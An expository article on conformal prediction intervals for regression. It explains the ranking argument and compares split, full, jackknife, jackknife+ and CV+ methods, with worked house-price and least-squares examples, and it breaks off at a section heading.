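# Conformal prediction intervals for regression and how they depend on the predictor

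## Regression, prediction intervals and the ranking argument

Regression estimates a number, such as a price or a temperature, from other facts about the same case. Most regression methods, from straight-line fits to neural networks, return a single number without indicating how far off it may be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that widens this number into a range and guarantees how often such ranges will contain the true value. The guarantee requires one assumption about the data and almost none about the regression method, but the width of the ranges depends heavily on which regression method is used.

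Before a house is sold, an estate agent knows its floor area and age and wants to predict its sale price. The floor area and age are the covariates, written x, and the sale price is the outcome, written y. The agent uses records of past sales to fit a predictor, which is a rule that maps covariates to a predicted outcome. The family the rule comes from, such as linear models or random forests, is its predictor class. Suppose the rule starts from $50,000, adds $2,500 for each square metre and subtracts $800 for each year of age. The predicted price of a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres is then $284,000. If the house sells for $300,000, the residual, which is the observed outcome minus the predicted outcome, is $16,000.

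A bare forecast of $284,000 gives the seller no idea whether $250,000 would be a surprise. A prediction interval does, for instance one from $254,000 to $314,000. The agent chooses a nominal level, the coverage rate asked for, written 1 − α; for a 90% interval α is 0.1. With n past cases and a new case numbered n + 1, the interval C(Xₙ₊₁) must satisfy

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality requires the price of the next house to fall inside the interval computed for it at least nine times in ten. An interval for the average price of all such houses would be narrower than this interval for a single sale, because individual prices vary around the average even when the agent knows that average exactly. An interval from zero to infinity would also satisfy the inequality, so users also care about efficiency, which means how narrow the intervals are at a given nominal level.

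### Why residuals on the fitted data mislead

The obvious way to build the interval is to use the predictor's errors on the sales it was fitted to. The agent fits the predictor to the n past sales, computes the n absolute residuals, and takes their 90th percentile. The interval is the new prediction plus or minus that value.

This usually gives intervals that are too narrow. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the recorded prices, which partly reflect chance circumstances of those sales, such as a buyer in a hurry. New sales have different circumstances, so the prediction errors for them are usually larger. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, attribute the shortfall in coverage to this overfitting, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that the recipe "can grossly undercover".

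The problem gets worse as the predictor becomes more flexible. Suppose a linear model with d coefficients is correct, the noise has variance σ², and the model is fitted to n houses by least squares, the standard method. The squared residuals on the fitted data then average σ²(1 − d/n), while the squared errors on new sales of the same houses average σ²(1 + d/n). With 100 houses and 5 coefficients, the two averages are close, and if the noise is normal and every house carries equal weight in the fit, the naive 90% interval covers about 88% of new prices. With 50 coefficients, the averages are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², and coverage drops to about 66%. An extreme case is a predictor that assigns each house the price of the most similar house on record. A house already on record is its own closest match, so every residual on the fitted data is zero. The interval shrinks to a point and will almost never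 contain the next price.

Barber and colleagues proved that for every sample size at which the recipe gives a finite interval, some combination of data distribution and regression method reduces its coverage to zero. They also expect undercoverage in ordinary practice. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is approximately right for large samples with an accurate predictor, but such accuracy generally depends on conditions the agent would like to avoid assuming, such as a correctly specified model.

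The problem is that the model was fitted to the old prices but not the new one, so the old residuals and the new residual are not comparable. Conformal methods make them comparable by either taking the old residuals from a calibration set, a group of cases held back from fitting, or including the new case in the fit with a trial price. Explaining why this equal treatment is enough requires one definition and a counting argument.

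### Exchangeability

The cases Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁, where Zᵢ = (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same after any permutation, so that every ordering of them is equally probable. The list includes the new case, Zₙ₊₁, so the assumption means that its position does not distinguish it from the past cases. If the agent shuffles a year's sale records and sets one aside to serve as the new house, the shuffling guarantees exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if the records are in date order while prices are rising, because the latest sale tends to be among the most expensive.

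Most machine learning assumes something stronger than exchangeability, that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Such draws are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are one example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives another, in which two variables, each 0 or 1, take the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each and the values (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but knowing one changes the probabilities for the other.

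For infinite sequences, assuming exchangeability is nearly the same as assuming independent, identically distributed data. A theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. The two assumptions differ for finite data sets, but the stronger assumption of independent, identically distributed data can make prediction intervals only a little narrower. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, reworks a result of Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman to show that one can convert any prediction method that is valid under the stronger assumption into a conformal one without losing much efficiency.

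### The ranking argument

A nonconformity score measures how badly a case fits the others. The simplest choice is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, where f is the predictor. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the old cases and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new one.

If the cases are exchangeable and the scoring rule treats all n + 1 of them alike, the scores are exchangeable too. This holds when the predictor comes from separate data, because the same fixed formula then scores every case and shuffling the cases only shuffles the scores. It also holds when the predictor is fitted to all n + 1 cases by a method that ignores their order. The naive recipe neither uses separate data for the fit nor includes all n + 1 cases in it.

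If no two of the n + 1 scores are equal, there are (n + 1)! ways to assign their sorted values to the cases. Given those values, exchangeability makes each assignment equally probable. The new case holds the smallest value in exactly n! of the assignments, the second smallest in another n!, and so on. The new score therefore has each rank with probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, and suppose that k is at most n. The new score has one of the k lowest ranks with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

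One gap remains. The ranking includes the new score, which the agent does not yet know, whereas a usable bound must come from the old scores alone. Consider the k-th smallest of the n old scores and call it q. If the new score is at most q, then at most k − 1 old scores lie below it, and its rank among all n + 1 is k or lower. If the new score exceeds q, at least k old scores lie below it, and its rank is at least k + 1. So "the new score ranks among the k lowest" and "the new score is at most q" describe the same event, and

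P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With absolute residuals, Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q means the new price lies within q of its prediction. Suppose the agent holds back 99 sales from fitting and wants 90% coverage, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest absolute residual is $30,000, the interval for the house above is $284,000 ± $30,000, or $254,000 to $314,000.

The n + 1 in the formula matters most in small samples. With ten old scores, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest, and the new score falls at or below it with probability 9/11, about 82%. The corrected formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, which selects the largest score. With eight scores it gives k = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the interval must be infinitely wide to keep the guarantee. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 scores, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

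Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), so it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Lei and colleagues added this upper bound to the older lower one. With at least 99 old scores, the bound keeps the coverage for a given predictor and score no more than one percentage point above the nominal level. Conformal intervals therefore do not reach their coverage by being overly cautious.

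### What the argument leaves out

The proof holds regardless of the predictor's quality because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size. A predictor that forecasts $1 for every house produces enormous residuals for old and new houses alike, so the new residual is still equally likely to take any rank. The interval is very wide, but it covers the next price as often as it should. A good predictor gives small residuals, a small q and a narrow interval at the same nominal level. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) concluded in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* that, with validity settled, "efficiency is the only thing we need to worry about".

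In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues tested conformal prediction intervals on the Boston Housing data, which record house values between $5,000 and $50,000 along with 13 covariates. For each of 100 random splits, they fitted ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, to 382 cases, computed scores on 99 others and tested the intervals on the remaining 25. They tried three kernels, functions that measure how similar two houses are and let a linear method fit curves. At the 90% level, the median width was between $9,500 and $9,900 for all three. At the 99% level, it was $15,400 and $16,100 for two of the kernels and $29,400 for the third, although all three covered roughly 99% of the test prices.

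The interval widths from this experiment are more instructive than its coverage figures. With 99 scores and no ties, the nominal 90% intervals should contain 90% of the outcomes on average, but they contained between 93.6% and 97.7%. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this as confirmation that the method works, though an excess of up to 7.7 points over 2,500 test predictions is hard to attribute to chance. For one kernel, the reported coverage even falls from 97.7% to 97.2% as the nominal level rises from 90% to 95%. This cannot happen if both levels are tested on the same splits, because the wider interval contains the narrower one.

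The guarantee is also only for marginal coverage, the probability that an interval contains the outcome, averaged over data sets and new cases. Conditional coverage is the same probability for cases with given covariate values, and it can be very different. If the intervals contain 94% of prices for most houses but only 54% for the oldest tenth, marginal coverage is still 90%. Coverage also varies between data sets, so an agent with an unusual set of past sales may get intervals that contain fewer than 90% of later prices. Lei and colleagues stress that conditional coverage at every covariate value is a much stronger property, and that intervals of finite length cannot achieve it without further assumptions.

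### Origins

Statisticians used ranks to build distribution-free regions in the 1940s, when Samuel Wilks worked on what he called tolerance regions. Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. Vovk recalls being impressed by how wholeheartedly Vladimir Vapnik, the originator of the support vector machine, accepted the assumption of independent, identically distributed data. He credits this with the method's quick development.

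*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013; first published in 1998) deals with classification into two classes. Its algorithm gives the new case each label in turn and fits a support vector machine to all the cases together. It then counts the support vectors, the cases that fix the boundary between the classes. If only 5% of the cases are support vectors and the new case is one of them, then by symmetry either the trial label is wrong or a one-in-twenty coincidence has occurred. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, the algorithm made 5 errors and an ordinary support vector machine made 1. Gammerman and colleagues therefore kept the machine's predictions and used the symmetry argument only to attach a degree of confidence to them. Conformal regression similarly takes a forecast from any predictor and uses ranks to set the margin around it.

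Versions for ridge regression followed in 1999 and 2001, but they required starting the computation again for every new case. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this in 2002 with the split version, which fits the predictor once and computes its scores on a calibration set. In 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) is a shorter introduction. Lei and colleagues extended the method to regression problems with more covariates than cases, and much of the recent statistical literature follows their notation and style.

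## How residuals become an interval: full, split and leave-one-out methods

Split and full conformal prediction are two ways of making old and new residuals comparable. Split conformal prediction holds back a calibration set, so it needs little computation but leaves less data for fitting the predictor. Full conformal prediction includes the new case in the fit and uses all the data, but it requires far more computation. Leave-one-out methods lie between the two, and most of them have a weaker coverage guarantee.

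### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction, takes four steps.

1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Fit a predictor f to the training set alone.
3. Compute the absolute residual |y − f(x)| of each calibration case and sort the m values.
4. Round (m + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k. The half-width q is the k-th smallest residual, or infinity if k is larger than m. The interval for a new case with covariates x runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

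Suppose the sorted calibration residuals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0. At the 80% level, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the half-width is the eighth value, 1.8. If the predictor gives 12 for the new case, the interval is 10.2 to 13.8. At 90% the half-width is the ninth value, 3.0. At 95% the product is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. The list has no tenth value, so the interval is infinite.

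Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe step 4 as a form of tuning, in which q is set to the smallest half-width at which the intervals cover a share (1 − α)(1 + 1/m) of the calibration cases. For nine cases and an 80% level, this share is 88.9%, or eight out of nine. The margin over 80% makes up for having only a rough estimate of the true coverage from nine cases.

In step 2, the agent can do almost anything with the training set, including discarding covariates, comparing several models and tuning the best one. The training sales may even come from another city. The ranking argument only requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable once the training set is fixed.

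The main drawback of splitting is that the predictor learns from fewer cases. Lei and colleagues use an even split for simplicity, but note that a larger training set may be worthwhile when the regression method is complex. A smaller calibration set makes the half-width more variable, because a single residual determines it. In the example above, the largest residual could be 300 instead of 3.0 and the 80% interval would stay the same. But if the calibration set had happened to include a case with a residual of 3.5 instead of the one with 1.8, the 80% half-width would have risen to 3.0.

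Two analysts with the same data can therefore report different intervals. One remedy is to split the data N times, build each interval at the stricter level 1 − α/N, and keep only the values that lie in all N intervals. This preserves the guarantee, since the N chances of a miss add up to at most α. However, Lei and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions and with a large sample, the result is almost always wider than the interval from one split, and they recommend a single split.

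### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction sets aside no data for calibration. It tests each possible outcome y of the new case separately to determine whether y belongs in the prediction set.

1. Add the new case, with y as its trial outcome, to the n old cases.
2. Fit the predictor to all n + 1 cases.
3. Compute the n + 1 absolute residuals from this fit.
4. Compute the p-value of y, which is the share of the n + 1 residuals that are at least as large as the new case's residual. The new case counts towards this share.
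5. Keep y if the p-value exceeds α, and repeat from step 1 with the next trial outcome.

A small p-value means that the new case would fit unusually badly if y were its outcome.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has four past sales, at $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $600,000, and predicts every price as the average of the sales in the fit. The nominal level is 80%, so α is 0.2. With a trial price of $700,000, the average of the five prices is $460,000. The old residuals are $260,000, $160,000, $40,000 and $140,000, and the new one is $240,000. Two of the five residuals are at least that large, so the p-value is 0.4 and the agent keeps $700,000. With a trial price of $800,000, the average rises to $480,000 and the new residual of $320,000 is the largest of the five. The p-value is 0.2, which does not exceed α, so the agent rejects $800,000.

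The decision changes at about $67,000 and $733,000, so the full conformal set runs between them. The naive method takes the average of the four old prices, $400,000, plus or minus the largest residual, which gives $200,000 to $600,000. The full conformal set is wider because each trial price pulls the average towards itself, just as each old price did.

Coverage depends on only one of these fits, the one in which the trial value equals the true outcome. In that fit all n + 1 cases are real, and the new residual is equally likely to have any rank. The agent does not know which fit this is, so has to try every value.

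The argument fails if the fitting method depends on the order of the cases. For example, if a method ignores the last case on its list and the new case always comes last, the predictor learns only from the old cases. Full conformal prediction then becomes the naive recipe and undercovers just as much. A method that gives recent sales more weight also depends on order, but it raises coverage if the new case gets the most weight. Split conformal prediction does not need a symmetric fitting method, because neither the calibration cases nor the new case is used in the fit.

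Both versions cover the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Lei and colleagues proved that, when no residuals are tied, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) for full conformal prediction and 1 − α + 2/(n + 2) for an even split. The limit is higher for the split because it ranks the new residual against n/2 old ones instead of n. With 198 past sales and a nominal level of 90%, the limits are about 90.5% and 91%.

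The condition about ties matters for very flexible predictors. A linear model with more coefficients than cases can pass through every point, including the trial point, whatever its value. All n + 1 residuals are then zero, so every p-value is 1 and the full conformal set is the whole number line. Barber and colleagues ran into this problem in simulations with 100 cases and up to 200 covariates. The split version still gave finite intervals, because its residuals come from cases outside the fit.

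### Computing the full conformal set

A full conformal set can also consist of separate pieces. The residuals of the old cases change with the trial value, so the new residual can move in and out of the top ranks more than once. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026) gives an example with a different score, which adds a case's own outcome to the squared outcomes of all the other cases. The kept values fall into two separate regions rather than a one-sided interval, even though the score increases steadily with the case's own outcome. This happens because a trial value y passes the comparison with an old outcome Yᵢ only if it lies outside the range between Yᵢ and 1 − Yᵢ.

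Hong and Nasreddine think a different problem is more serious. An outcome such as a price has infinitely many possible values, so analysts test a grid of them and fill in the gaps. The coverage theorem applies to the exact set, not to this approximation. The true price almost never lies on the grid, so usually none of the fits includes the new case with its true outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the grid generally works well anyway, and they give a version that restores the guarantee. It also rounds the old outcomes to the grid before fitting, so that old and new cases are again treated the same way. A coarse grid takes less computation but makes the predictor less accurate, since it is fitted to rounded prices.

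For linear regression and some related methods, exact formulas make the grid unnecessary. Hong and Nasreddine also seek an exact interval, but without fitting a model. Their score combines the square of the outcome with a weighted sum of the covariates, and simple algebra gives the endpoints of the interval.

This simplicity can make the intervals much longer. In a simulation with 100 old cases and a linear relationship, the new two-sided 90% intervals had an average length of 6.16, against 2.18 for split conformal prediction with least squares. An interval that ignored the covariates would need a length of about 6.1 there, and one built on the true line about 2.1. The score gained nothing from the covariates because it depends on the trial outcome only through its square, which centres the set on zero whatever the new case's covariates are. In a simulation with exponential and heavy-tailed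 terms, where a straight line fits badly, the new intervals were shorter, at 18.17 against 21.78.

The guarantee for the two-sided intervals also has a gap. Hong and Nasreddine set one constant of the score using the old outcomes and the new covariates, which treats the new case differently from the others, so the ranking argument does not strictly apply. Coverage in their three simulations was nevertheless between 90% and 92%. They are right to warn about grids, but their score is a poor substitute for a good predictor.

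### The jackknife and why it can fail

The jackknife, an older method, uses every case for both fitting and calibration and needs no trial values. For each of the n old cases, it fits the predictor to the other n − 1 and computes the absolute error on the case left out, called the leave-one-out residual. It then fits the predictor to all n cases. The interval is this last fit's prediction for the new case, plus or minus a high quantile of the n leave-one-out residuals.

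The jackknife computes each residual on a case left out of the fit, so it avoids the naive method's problem with overfitting. But the residuals come from predictors fitted to n − 1 cases, while the interval is centred on the prediction of one fitted to n. This difference usually matters little, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it can matter, using a deliberately artificial regression method that always predicts 0 if fitted to an even number of cases and 1 if fitted to an odd number. Suppose every outcome is 0 and n is odd. Each leave-one-out fit uses an even number of cases and predicts 0, so every residual is zero. The final fit uses an odd number and predicts 1, so the interval is the single point 1 and never contains the outcome.

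A milder version of this failure occurs with ordinary least squares. Barber and colleagues simulated 100 cases from a linear model with between 5 and 200 covariates, at a nominal level of 90%. The jackknife covered about 90% of new outcomes when there were clearly fewer covariates than cases, but only around 50% with 100 covariates. At that point least squares has just enough coefficients to fit every case exactly, and removing one case can change the coefficients drastically.

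The jackknife does have a coverage guarantee for stable methods. Suppose removing one old case changes the prediction for the new case by more than ε with probability at most ν. Barber and colleagues proved that the jackknife interval, extended by ε at each end, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. For a predictor that averages the outcomes of the K nearest neighbours, ε is zero and ν is K/n, because removing a case has no effect unless it is one of the K neighbours. With five neighbours and 50,000 cases, a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed at least 88% coverage. With 2,000 cases the guarantee falls to 80%, so it is useful mainly for large samples.

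### The jackknife+ and CV+

Barber and colleagues repaired the jackknife with a small change and called the result the jackknife+. It drops the final fit and uses the leave-one-out predictors for the new case instead. For each old case i, it takes the prediction for the new case from the fit without case i, then subtracts and adds case i's leave-one-out residual. This gives n lower values and n upper values. The interval runs from the lower value with rank α(n + 1), rounded down, to the upper value with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

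In the example of the four house sales, the average without the $200,000 sale is about $467,000, and the residual of that sale is about $267,000. Subtracting the residual from this average and adding it gives about $200,000 and $733,000. The other three sales give the pairs $300,000 and $567,000, $233,000 and $500,000, and $67,000 and $600,000. At the 80% level, the jackknife+ takes the smallest lower value and the largest upper value, giving an interval from $67,000 to $733,000. This matches the full conformal interval, although the two generally differ. The ordinary jackknife gives a narrower interval, $400,000 ± $267,000, or $133,000 to $667,000, because it does not account for how much the average changes when a sale is left out.

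The jackknife+ also gives the right answer with the absurd odd-and-even method. Its leave-one-out predictions for the new case and its residuals are all 0, so the interval is the single point 0.

For any data distribution and any symmetric fitting method, the jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. The proof compares all pairs among the n + 1 cases, including the new one with its true outcome. For each pair, it considers a predictor fitted to the other n − 1 cases, and the case with the larger residual wins. If the true outcome lies outside the jackknife+ interval, the new case must win at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

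Suppose that s of the players have that many wins. Each of them plays n matches, so each fails to win at most α(n + 1) − 1. These s players also play s(s − 1)/2 matches against one another, and every match leaves at least one player without a win. Hence

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1),

which means that s is less than 2α(n + 1). By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be among these s players, so the probability of a miss is at most 2α.

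The factor of 2 arises because each match uses a different predictor. With one common predictor, as in full conformal prediction, the residuals form a single ranking, so only four of ten players can have six or more wins. With a different predictor for each match, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a tournament of ten in which seven players have six wins each. Barber and colleagues also proved that coverage can come close to 1 − 2α in large samples, by constructing a distribution and a regression method for which it does.

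Such cases seem to be rare in practice. In the least-squares simulation, the jackknife+ kept its coverage at about 90% even with 100 covariates, and its intervals were only slightly wider than those of the jackknife. For stable methods the two are nearly the same, and *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves that they become equivalent as the sample grows. A user who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can set the nominal level of the jackknife+ to 95%. The jackknife-minmax instead extends the interval from the lowest to the highest leave-one-out prediction before adding the margin. It guarantees coverage of 1 − α, but Barber and colleagues found its intervals generally too wide.

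Fitting the predictor n times may still be too slow. CV+ divides the cases into K groups, called folds, and leaves out one fold at a time, so it needs only K fits. The rest works as in the jackknife+. The coverage guarantee is slightly lower than 1 − 2α, by at most √(2/n). With 1,000 cases, ten folds and a nominal level of 90%, a sharper version of the bound guarantees at least 78.2% coverage. The intervals also tend to be slightly wider than those of the jackknife+, since each predictor learns from 90% of the cases instead of all but one. CV+ is closely related to cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced earlier. The cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval and is often identical to it, but it can consist of separate pieces.

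### What each method spends

The methods differ in how many fits they need, how much data goes into each fit and what they guarantee in return.

| Method | Number of fits | Cases in each fit | Guaranteed coverage | Depends on a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, even split | 1 | n/2 | 1 − α | yes |
| Full conformal | one per trial value and new case | n + 1 | 1 − α | no |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | n − 1, and n for the last | none | no |
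| Jackknife+ | n | n − 1 | 1 − 2α | no |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | n − 1 | 1 − α | no |
| CV+ with K folds | K | n − n/K | slightly below 1 − 2α | yes |

Suppose an agent has 1,000 past sales, wants intervals for 500 new houses and uses a predictor that takes one second to fit. Fitting takes one second for split conformal prediction, ten seconds for CV+ with ten folds and about 17 minutes for the jackknife+. Full conformal prediction with a grid of 200 trial prices per house needs 100,000 fits, or about 28 hours. The jackknife+ must also store 1,000 fitted predictors and apply each of them to every new house, which is slow for methods such as nearest neighbours that do most of their computation at prediction time.

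Leave-one-out residuals take much less computation for some predictors. For least squares and several related methods, rescaling the ordinary residuals gives the leave-one-out residuals without refitting. For random forests and other ensembles, combining the existing members that were trained without a given case gives a leave-one-out prediction for that case. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) combines this idea with the jackknife+.

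The extra computing is worthwhile if the additional cases improve the predictor enough. Barber and colleagues compared the methods on three real data sets, covering crime rates, comments on blog posts and use of medical care. They trained ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on 200 cases at a time and repeated each experiment 20 times. They left out full conformal prediction because it was too slow. The jackknife usually gave the narrowest intervals, followed by the jackknife+, CV+ with ten folds and split conformal prediction. The split intervals were sometimes about as narrow as those of the jackknife+ and sometimes much wider.

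A training sample of 200 favours methods that hold out few cases, because an even split leaves only 100 for fitting. Barber and colleagues expect split conformal prediction to do well when the data set is large and the best predictor is simple. The effect of losing data can depend strongly on the predictor. In the least-squares simulation, the width of the split intervals peaked at about 50 covariates, where the number of coefficients matched the 50 training cases, while problems with the other methods appeared near 100 covariates.

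The guarantees in the table are averages over data sets. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on covariates known only to exceed some value, points out that the coverage of full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ can be arbitrarily low for a particular data set unless the fitting method is stable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that any procedure that ignores the order of the old cases and guarantees coverage of 1 − α for all exchangeable data is equivalent to full conformal prediction with some score. Analysts who want narrower intervals under this guarantee therefore need a better score, which means a better predictor when the score is the absolute residual.

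## Linear models: least squares, ridge regression and the lasso

For least squares and ridge regression, a single fit to the old cases gives the exact full conformal prediction set for any new case, with no grid or refitting. Linear models also have classical prediction intervals, which assume normal noise. Comparing the two methods shows the disadvantage of conformal prediction when the noise is normal and its advantage when it is not.

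### Residuals as straight lines

A linear model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the covariates. Least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the sum of squared residuals. Ridge regression adds a penalty to this sum, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. With λ = 0 it is the same as least squares.

Let X be the table of covariates, with one row for each of the n + 1 cases, and let Y be the column of outcomes, with the trial value y in last place. The predictions for all the cases are HY, where

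H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call H the hat matrix, because they write predictions as Ŷ and H puts the hat on Y. If λ is fixed in advance, H depends only on the covariates and not on any outcome. The residuals are (I − H)Y. Since y appears only in the last place of Y, the residual of case i is

eᵢ(y) = aᵢ + bᵢy,

where aᵢ combines the old outcomes and bᵢ is the i-th entry in the last column of I − H. Every residual therefore follows a straight line as the trial value changes.

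An old case counts towards the p-value of y if its absolute residual is at least as large as the new case's. It can start or stop counting only where its line meets the new case's line or the mirror image of that line. Each old case has at most two such points, so the p-value can change at no more than 2n trial values. The exact prediction set can then be computed in four steps.

1. Compute aᵢ and bᵢ for all n + 1 cases.
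2. For each old case, solve aᵢ + bᵢy = ±(aₙ₊₁ + bₙ₊₁y). The solutions are its end-points.
3. Sort all the end-points.
4. Go through them from left to right, keeping count of the old cases whose absolute residual is at least as large as the new one. Keep every stretch on which (count + 1)/(n + 1) exceeds α.

Once the lines are known, sorting is the slowest step and takes O(n log n) time. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this method to Nouretdinov and colleagues (2001). It also works for K-nearest-neighbour and kernel ridge regression, because their predictions are also weighted sums of the outcomes. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) describes a variant that ranks signed residuals. This variant computes the lower and upper limits separately, each at level α/2, and needs only one end-point per old case for each limit.

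The end-points have a simple form, which Burnaev and Vovk (2018), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, use for signed residuals. Fit the model to the n old cases alone. Let ŷ be its prediction for the new case and rᵢ its residual for old case i. Let X₀ be the table of old covariates, and define

gᵢ = xᵢᵀ(X₀ᵀX₀ + λI)⁻¹xₙ₊₁,

with g for the same expression when xₙ₊₁ also replaces xᵢ. If u stands for (y − ŷ)/(1 + g), then adding the new case to the fit makes its own residual u and changes the residual of old case i from rᵢ to rᵢ − gᵢu. Setting the two equal, or equal with opposite signs, gives the end-points

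ŷ + (1 + g)rᵢ/(1 + gᵢ) and ŷ − (1 + g)rᵢ/(1 − gᵢ).

The analyst needs to invert the matrix only once, however many new cases there are. If every gᵢ lies between −1 and 1, each old case counts only between its two end-points. These ranges all contain ŷ, so the prediction set is a single interval.

### A worked example

Suppose the model is a line through the origin and the old cases (x, y) are (1, 1.2), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.3) and (4, 3.9). The new case has x = 2. Least squares on the old cases gives a slope of 30.5/30, or about 1.02, and a prediction of 2.03. Adding the new case with trial value y changes the slope to (30.5 + 2y)/34, which gives the following residuals.

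| Case | Residual | Counts towards the p-value when y is between |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 0.303 − 0.059y | 1.81 and 2.23 |
| (2, 1.9) | 0.106 − 0.118y | 1.90 and 2.21 |
| (3, 3.3) | 0.609 − 0.176y | 1.68 and 2.27 |
| (4, 3.9) | 0.312 − 0.235y | 1.88 and 2.29 |
| (2, y) | −1.794 + 0.882y | always |

The 80% prediction set contains the values whose p-value exceeds 0.2. The new case contributes one fifth by itself, so at least one old case must also count, which happens for values from 1.68 to 2.29. At the 60% level at least two old cases must count, and the set shrinks to the range from 1.81 to 2.27.

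The 80% set extends 0.35 below the prediction and 0.26 above it. A low trial value pulls the line down, away from the third case, which already lies above the line. The third residual therefore grows along with the new one, so the trial value must fall further before the new residual is the largest.

### Leverage and the choice of residual

The leverage hᵢ of case i is the i-th diagonal entry of H, which is the amount by which the case's prediction rises when its own outcome rises by one. In the example, the leverage is x²/34, which is 0.03 at x = 1 and 0.47 at x = 4. A case with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, so its raw residual understates its distance from the line fitted to the other cases. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) prefers leave-one-out residuals for judging predictions.

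For least squares and ridge regression, the leave-one-out residual is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The studentised residual, eᵢ/√(1 − hᵢ), lies between the raw and leave-one-out residuals in size. If the noise has variance σ², raw least-squares residuals have variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), and studentising makes their variances equal. Both divisors depend only on the covariates, so the residuals are still linear in y and the same algorithm works. Raw, leave-one-out and studentised residuals all treat the n + 1 cases alike, so they guarantee the same coverage.

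They can still give very different sets. The next table shows the 80% sets for the example and for a second new case at x = 6, well outside the old data. The last column gives the classical interval, ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + g), where s is the estimated standard deviation of the noise and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution.

| New case | Raw | Studentised | Leave-one-out | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
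| x = 2 | 1.68 to 2.29 | 1.64 to 2.41 | 1.59 to 2.60 | 1.65 to 2.41 |
| x = 6 | 4.73 to 7.93 | 5.39 to 6.85 | 5.68 to 6.52 | 5.57 to 6.63 |

At x = 2 the raw residuals give the narrowest set. The leave-one-out correction nearly doubles the residual of the old case at x = 4, so the new residual has to be larger before it stands out. At x = 6 the order reverses, because the new case has a leverage of 0.55 and pulls the fitted line toward its trial value. This keeps its raw residual small, so even poor trial values can stay in the set. The leave-one-out correction more than doubles that residual.

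Raw residuals stop working further out. At x = 8 the value of gᵢ for the fourth case is 1.07, so its residual changes faster than that of the new case and is larger at extreme trial values. The 80% set therefore contains every number except those between 0.3 and 4.2, although the prediction is 8.1. With leave-one-out residuals, the set runs from 7.75 to 8.47. Burnaev and Nazarov (2016), in *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression*, list all the forms that the range for one old case can take: an interval, a half-line, everything outside an interval, the whole line or nothing.

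These differences are largest in small samples. The leverages in a least-squares fit add up to the number of coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 1,000 cases they average 0.01 and the three scores nearly agree. In *On-line predictive linear regression*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2009) saw no significant difference in their experience and used raw residuals. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) consider the literature inconclusive. Their method approximates a neural network by a linear model around its fitted weights, and studentised residuals worked best in their experiments.

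Split conformal prediction cannot use this form of studentising. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (2025) points out that the method has to score cases that were not used to fit the model, and these cases have no leverage in the fit.

### The cost of dropping the normal assumption

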